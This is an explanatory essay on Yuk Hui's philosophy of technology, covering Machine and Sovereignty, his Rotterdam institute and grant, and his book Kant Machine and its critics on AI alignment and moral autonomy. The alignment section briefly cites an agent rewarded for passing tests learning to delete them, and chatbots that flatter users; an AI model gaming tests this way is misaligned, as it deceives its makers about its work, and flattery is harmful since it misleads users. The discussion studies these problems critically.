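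Hui asks how art could change technology, which reverses the usual question. He asks it because he thinks the wish to calculate everything succeeds only in making results predictable, and that people need to cultivate a relation to the unknown if they want an open future. He looks for that relation in more than one artistic tradition. In Greek tragedy, a hero meets a fate he cannot escape and affirms it. Hui gave Erasmus University Rotterdam a modern example, the jazz guitarist Django Reinhardt, who lost the use of two fingers and became a better player by making the accident necessary to his music. *Shanshui* painting has no such hero. Mist and blank silk both separate and join the mountains and the water, and any human figure is tiny and has nothing to overcome.

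The comparison makes it plausible that artists in different traditions have dealt differently with what they cannot control, but it is less clear how a painting could change a machine. The network tried a practical approach with Kai Wu Studio, a three-month residency in Guangzhou that gives artists equipment and a technical collaborator. One of the first projects was a floating wetland that steers itself. The museum also took eight artists and designers to three technology companies, where it says they observed "the actual distance between art and technology".

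### *Machine and Sovereignty*

Hui wrote much of the last volume during the pandemic, shortly after moving to what he calls "the unrestful Hong Kong". As borders closed and nationalism rose, he began to find the political philosophy he was reading uncomfortably concrete.

The book, published in October 2024, treats political forms such as the city-state, the empire and the modern state as technological phenomena. Hui calls them "megamachines", a term he takes from the American historian Lewis Mumford, who used it for large organisations of people and tools, such as the one that built the pyramids. Digital Milieu's *Machine and Sovereignty* adds the premise that each political form depends on a "political epistemology", a way of knowing that makes the form look rational. Hegel saw the state as an organism whose members become free through the whole. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined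 the Nazi party in 1933, defended the *Großraum* ("large space"), a region where one leading power keeps outside powers from intervening.

Hui thinks planetary politics must go beyond both Hegel and Schmitt. Cera Tan explains why in *Yuk Hui, 'Machine and Sovereignty'*, a review for *Theory, Culture & Society*. Hegel's model of the state as an organism applies only within its borders, and beyond them states fall back into geopolitics. Schmitt's regions fit badly with digital platforms, which weaken territorial power while depending on it.

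The practical problem is technological competition between states. Hui told Erasmus University Rotterdam that this competition worsens the ecological crisis, even where governments have policies to cut emissions, because it means exploiting more resources and increasing production. Competition also leads rivals to adopt the same machines, since a state that fears falling behind will copy whatever its opponent has.

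Hui's alternative is "epistemological diplomacy", in which relations between states would also concern ways of knowing and of making technology. He pictures local forms of thought as fragments, each its own small system, that join through resonance into an organic whole that stays open. To explain why states would cooperate, he considers whether science and technology could be a gift like the one imagined by the Japanese philosopher Kojin Karatani, in which a country gives its military sovereignty to the United Nations. He also discusses Kant's hope that trade would discipline states, because others would refuse to do business with those that behaved badly.

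Tan objects that the problems of sovereignty persist in this proposal. She relies on Jacques Derrida, for whom a gift that brings a return becomes an exchange. She argues that once a nation hands its technology to an international body, that technology re-enters the same economy of power. Her related worry about recursivity is that a system absorbing every accident may only become more complete, and she finds no definitive answer to this in the book.

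Derrida's standard is too strict for diplomacy, since no treaty could meet it. But a less strict version of Tan's point still holds, because a country that gives another its telecommunications network also gains influence over the recipient. The gift also fits poorly with technodiversity, because if every country receives the same science and technology and cannot refuse it, the result may be the single line of development that Hui opposes. Kant's remedy has a similar weakness. Only a state that controls its borders can refuse to trade, and governments already use that power to compete in technology by denying their rivals advanced chips.

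## The Rotterdam chair and the argument about AI alignment

Hui has held the Chair of Human Conditions in Rotterdam since September 2023 and published *Machine and Sovereignty* while there. In 2026 he followed it with *Kant Machine*, a short book on what AI can know and judge. That July he told an interviewer that people are asking the wrong question in the debate on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions, norms or values.

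### The chair, the institute and the grant

The Erasmus School of Philosophy set up the chair after Jos de Mul, its professor of philosophical anthropology, left. It comes with a research programme on social and ecological crises and the growing technical complexity of everyday life. Hui told Erasmus University Rotterdam that he wanted to build a research community to think about the condition of the whole planet, beyond the problems of Western philosophy. In his first year he taught a bachelor's course on Simondon and finished *Post-Europe* (2024), whose title comes from a concept of the Czech phenomenologist Jan Patočka.

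In 2025 Erasmus University Rotterdam founded the Erasmus Institute for Philosophy and Technology, with Hui as director. The institute has four themes, each paired with a Greek word: contemporary technological thought (*logos*), computation and automation (*episteme*), art and technology (*poiesis*), and technology and planetarization (*kosmos*). The last three follow the order of Hui's trilogy.

In February 2026 the Dutch Research Council awarded Hui a Vici grant for his project "Technodiversity: A New Lens on AI". Vici grants are for very experienced researchers. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Professor Yuk Hui Awarded NWO Vici Grant* puts the sum at 1.5 million euros. Erasmus Magazine's *Two Vici grants for researchers ESE and ESPhil* describes this as the maximum, and reports that the council made 39 awards from 384 preliminary applications.

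The project has three parts. First, Hui will reconstruct the history of the ideas about knowledge that underlie AI. Second, he will write a critique of the political economy of automation, asking how AI differs from the industrial machines of the nineteenth century. This could answer Lovink's old complaint that Hui's philosophy of computing lacked a political angle. Third, he will look outside Western thought for other ways of conceiving AI. This part is the most distinctive and probably the hardest, because it calls for the kind of example he could not give Skinner.

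The university's profile of Hui still listed him in both posts in November 2026. That month he was due to speak in Tokyo with Yoichiro Miyake, who developed the AI for the video game *Final Fantasy XV*. Killscreen's *Yuko Hasegawa pairs Yuk Hui with a game AI architect* (2026) explains that the game uses three AI systems. One monitors the player and adjusts the game, another controls each character, and the third analyses the terrain. The organisers asked whether people could understand AI as several interacting intelligences. The game's design is plural, but it falls short of technodiversity in Hui's sense because all three systems serve one game and one idea of what the software is for.

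### Cartesian and Humean machines

*Kant Machine* (Hui, 2026) devotes a chapter to each of three questions: what could be called an intelligent machine, whether machines can be moral, and whether an algorithm for perpetual peace exists. Hui had begun on the first question in *On the Limit of Artificial Intelligence* (Hui, 2021), where he returned to the dispute between Dreyfus and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He recast the dispute as a conflict between mechanism and organism to expose the limits of Dreyfus's critique.

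In the book he compares two kinds of AI with the two schools of philosophy that Kant tried to get beyond. "Cartesian" machines work by explicit rules and deduction, as the symbolic programs of the 1950s did. "Humean" machines learn from data and deal in probabilities. They are named after David Hume, who held that people believe in causes because they are used to seeing one thing follow another. *The Philosophy Behind Artificial Intelligence*, published in the online magazine 421, gives the example of Uber's fares. A Cartesian fare program might contain the rule that prices rise by a fifth after midnight. It could work out the price of any ride at one in the morning, but it could not adjust the price for a concert unless someone had written a rule for that. A Humean program would look at millions of past rides and raise the price when many people on one street opened the app, without having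 any concept of a concert.

Kant thought that the mind orders sensory input using forms it already has, such as space, time and the concept of cause. Hui concludes that intelligence is "transcendental", Kant's word for what concerns the conditions that make experience possible.

In *The Thinking Machine*, a response to the book, Alex Taek-Gwang Lee (2026) doubts that the two kinds of machine were ever so different. He cites a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who simplified the neuron to a device that either fires or does not. A neuron that fires only when both of its inputs fire computes the logical "and", so the first neural networks were also logic machines. Present language models are mixed as well. Engineers fix the architecture, the way the system cuts text into pieces and the measure of error before training starts, and training on data then adjusts the parameters.

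Lee considers this more Kantian than Hui's contrast, because the network processes data according to conditions it has beforehand. His correction helps Hui, who wanted to use Kant as the way between the two schools. But the comparison is limited, because Kant believed that all human experience must have the forms he described, whereas an engineer can change how a model divides text.

### More data and more knowledge

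In his July interview with the Dutch *Filosofie Magazine*, which Erasmus University Rotterdam summarises, Hui criticised the assumption that larger datasets automatically produce more knowledgeable machines. He cited "Funes the Memorious", a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a man who cannot forget anything. It bothers Funes that the dog he saw from the side at 3:14 has the same name as the dog he saw from the front a minute later. He remembers so many particulars that he cannot form the general idea of a dog.

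This is partly a claim about what machines can do, so their results count for or against it. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *来自哲学与艺术的思考* ("Thoughts from philosophy and art", 2026) that a mathematician at Anthropic had announced proving the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood cases. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Computers had checked more than ten trillion of these points and found every one on the line, but this was not a proof because there are infinitely many.

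So far this favours Hui, since ten trillion individual cases were not enough to establish the general statement. But the proof is evidence against a stronger claim in 421's account of the book, that Humean machines cannot predict anything that nobody has fed into them. Claude had no existing proof of the hypothesis to recall. The mathematician did part of the work, but a system that could only repeat its training data would have been little help with a problem open for more than 160 years.

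Funes resembles a database more than a trained model. A model has to find patterns that let it handle cases it has not seen, and engineers test it on such cases. Hui is right that the quantity of data alone does not explain this ability, because the architecture and the training method matter too. If he meant that machines trained on data cannot reach new general results, he was wrong. He might still say that Claude helped to produce a proof without knowing anything, but then the disagreement would be about what "knowing" means, not about the size of the dataset.

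### The Kantian test

No mathematical result could refute Hui's claim about morality. He starts from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to replace the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. In its usual form, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Colin Allen and colleagues later adapted the game to moral questions as the Moral Turing Test, as *On the criteria of the imitation for the artificial intelligent systems* (2023) recounts. Language models already do well in such comparisons. Readers who did not know the source have rated a model's moral judgments above those of people.

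Hui thinks this measures the wrong thing. David Roome (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes Hui's proposal to adopt "the Kantian Moral Test as the only veritable test". The test is whether a machine has moral autonomy, which for Kant means giving oneself the moral law through reason. The opposite is heteronomy, following a law that comes from elsewhere.

Kant's law tells people to act only on a maxim, a personal principle, that they could will everyone to follow. This sounds like a procedure that an engineer could program, and Powers considered how a computer might process it in *Machines and Moral Reasoning*. Suppose a company builds such a check into a writing assistant. A user wants a letter asking a friend for a loan and promising to repay it, but he has told the assistant that he can't. The program first states his maxim: when I need money, I will borrow it on a promise I cannot keep. It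 then works out what would happen if everyone did this. Nobody would believe such promises, so nobody would lend. The program does not write the letter, because the maxim would defeat its own purpose if everyone followed it.

Kant reached the same verdict on this case. The program still fails Hui's standard, because its engineers chose the check. Lee agrees and writes that such a system "executes a procedure whose normative authority remains external". If the company replaced the check with one for revenue, the program would apply it in the same way. A second program that examined the first would not solve the problem, because somebody would have to choose its criterion too.

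The first step raises another difficulty, because the user can describe his plan in more than one way. He might call it borrowing on a false promise when his child is ill and nobody will ever find out, which is a different maxim and might pass. Someone has to decide which description fits the case, and Kant himself argued that rules cannot fully govern such decisions, because people would need a further rule for applying each rule.

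People also get their first moral rules from others. For Kant, the source of a rule matters less than the reason for following it. A woman who learned honesty from her parents can ask whether they were right, and remain honest because she sees that they were. But an examiner could not observe whether she is honest for that reason. Kant wrote that if we knew all of a person's motives and circumstances, we could predict their conduct as surely as an eclipse and still call them free. So nobody could establish by watching people that they pass the Kantian test.

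According to Erasmus University Rotterdam, Hui holds that machines by definition cannot have moral autonomy, because they always follow rules that someone else has imposed. If so, no machine could pass a test of moral autonomy, whatever it did, and "test" is a misleading name for a distinction between concepts. The distinction is still useful because it explains why a machine's ability to write well about morality is poor evidence that it is a moral agent.

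### Lee and Roome on autonomy

The two reviewers read Hui differently. Lee complains that Hui moves too quickly from complexity to reflection and autonomy, while Roome thinks Hui denies machines moral autonomy and praises him for it. Roome is right about Hui's position. The passage Roome quotes distinguishes self-legislation from imitation, and in the interview Hui rules out self-legislation for machines altogether. Even Lee reports that Hui does not think persuasive moral language makes a machine a moral agent.

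Lee's complaint fits the first chapter better. There, he says, Hui tells a continuous history in which mechanical execution becomes feedback, feedback becomes learning, and learning becomes reflection. What holds this history together is recursivity. Hui calls it the "soul" of generative AI. Lee answers that the word covers several different operations. Two of them occur in every large language model:

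Training: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Generation: xₜ₊₁ ~ p_θ(x | x₁, …, xₜ)

In training, the computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters θ in small steps of size η to reduce the error L. In generation, the model adds each new piece of text x based on the text so far. Both operations return to an earlier result, but generation normally only lengthens the text, without changing the parameters. The model does not set L in either case. A company may later use people's conversations to train a new version, but that is the company's decision, and Lee warns against treating it as the model's own development.

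Hui had similarly moved from a function that calls itself to feedback in general when he explained recursivity to Lovink. The shift matters more here because "autonomy" also has two meanings. It can mean regulating oneself, as a thermostat does, or giving oneself a moral law, as a person can. Readers of Hui can easily confuse the two. 421, for example, calls the cybernetic machine autonomous and "not heteronomous" partly because it can program other machines.

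Roome makes the opposite mistake when he writes that Hui sees AI as still bound to mechanical and statistical operation. Hui told *Filosofie Magazine* that a clock stops when one gear is missing, whereas a spider that loses two legs regains its balance and walks on. He thinks machines with feedback increasingly behave like the spider. He therefore believes that machines are becoming organic in how they work but cannot become moral.

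Roome's main criticism is that Hui's moral agent is "formal and solitary". Writing from practical theology, he argues that people form their character slowly, in the company of others and under the pressure of real situations. He is less worried about a machine becoming conscious than about an overburdened person handing difficult moral decisions to a fluent system. For example, a hospital chaplain who has a chatbot write what she will say to each bereaved family may never learn to sit with them, even if she never says anything wrong.

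Hui shares the worry, since he said in the interview that people cannot outsource judgement. But Kant's distinction does not explain how people learn to judge, so Roome has found a real gap. The gap is surprising because Hui had argued in Paris that individuals and groups take shape together, a theory that would have let him describe the agent as less solitary.

### Whether alignment needs a moral machine

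Hui makes two objections to the alignment debate. The first is that norms differ between cultures and even within one country, so engineers have no single set of human norms to build in. Lee accepts this and draws the political conclusion that alignment concerns the procedures by which people negotiate norms and the institutions they can hold responsible for AI. He adds that appeals to national or cultural values can treat a divided community as if it agreed. Hui's remark about differences within a country shows that he sees this danger, but a project on "local" AI will have to deal with it in practice, for example when a government asks for a chatbot that respects national values and dissidents question who defined them.

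The second objection is that a machine only ever follows rules set by others. Even if this is true, it does not affect most work on safety and obedience, because that work does not require a moral agent. The philosopher Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu also denies that AI systems are moral agents, according to the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, but she thinks engineers can use Kant's principles to guide how the systems behave. A bank that installs the writing assistant wants it to always refuse to write fraudulent letters, whether or not it does so out of respect for the moral law.

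Hui's premise also leaves out the problem that many alignment researchers work on. Engineers rarely write a trained system's behaviour as rules. They reward certain results, and the system may learn something they did not intend. An agent rewarded for making a program pass its tests might learn to delete the tests. The agent is still heteronomous in Kant's sense, because it has not given itself a law, but it isn't doing what its makers wanted, so somebody has to find out what it has learned and correct it.

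The objection is stronger against attempts to give a machine good values and then let it decide. 421 finds Kantian overtones in Anthropic's "constitutional AI", a method in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. In Hui's terms this is still heteronomy, because the company wrote the principles and chose the training. The revisions may well improve the answers, but the company remains responsible for the principles.

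Obedience is also a limited aim. Hui mentioned weapons that select their own targets and chatbots that tell people what they want to hear. A weapon may carry out an unjust order perfectly, and a flattering chatbot may do exactly what its owner and user want. Technical work on control can make such systems more reliable, but it cannot settle whether people should build them.

### An algorithm for peace

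Disagreement over norms becomes more dangerous between states. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed a federation of free states and a right of foreigners to hospitality. Hui asks whether an algorithm could bring about such a peace, and rejects the idea of a planetary superintelligence that would calculate it from above. Suppose one country dams a river to produce electricity and its neighbour downstream needs the water for its fields. A program can predict the flow for every setting of the dam. To choose a setting, it needs a weight for each country's claim, but the countries are fighting about those weights. One appeals to sovereignty over its territory and the other to a fair share of common water, and both present their principles as universal.

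Hui's own "peace machine" is a recursive process in which countries repeatedly revise their arrangements through conflict, negotiation, law and trade. He does not expect the conflicts to end, and in a line Roome quotes, he writes that "conflicts are necessary, but wars are not unavoidable". Lee finds this the more persuasive use of recursivity but points out that it is not an algorithm in the technical sense. Hui does not specify a set of possible states, a rule for moving from one to the next or a way to tell when the process has reached its goal.

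A recursive process can also lead to war. In an arms race, each state responds to what the other built in response to it. Hui sees something like this in AI. He told *Filosofie Magazine* that both Silicon Valley and China accelerated their plans in 2017, the year Vladimir Putin said that whoever controls AI will control the world. He compared this with Henri Bergson's warning in 1914 that Germany's machines had grown faster than its inner maturity. Recursion alone cannot explain why states would return to negotiation instead of to their weapons. Kant relied on the burdens of war and the profits of trade to push them towards law, but those burdens may deter governments less if they expect machines to do the fighting.
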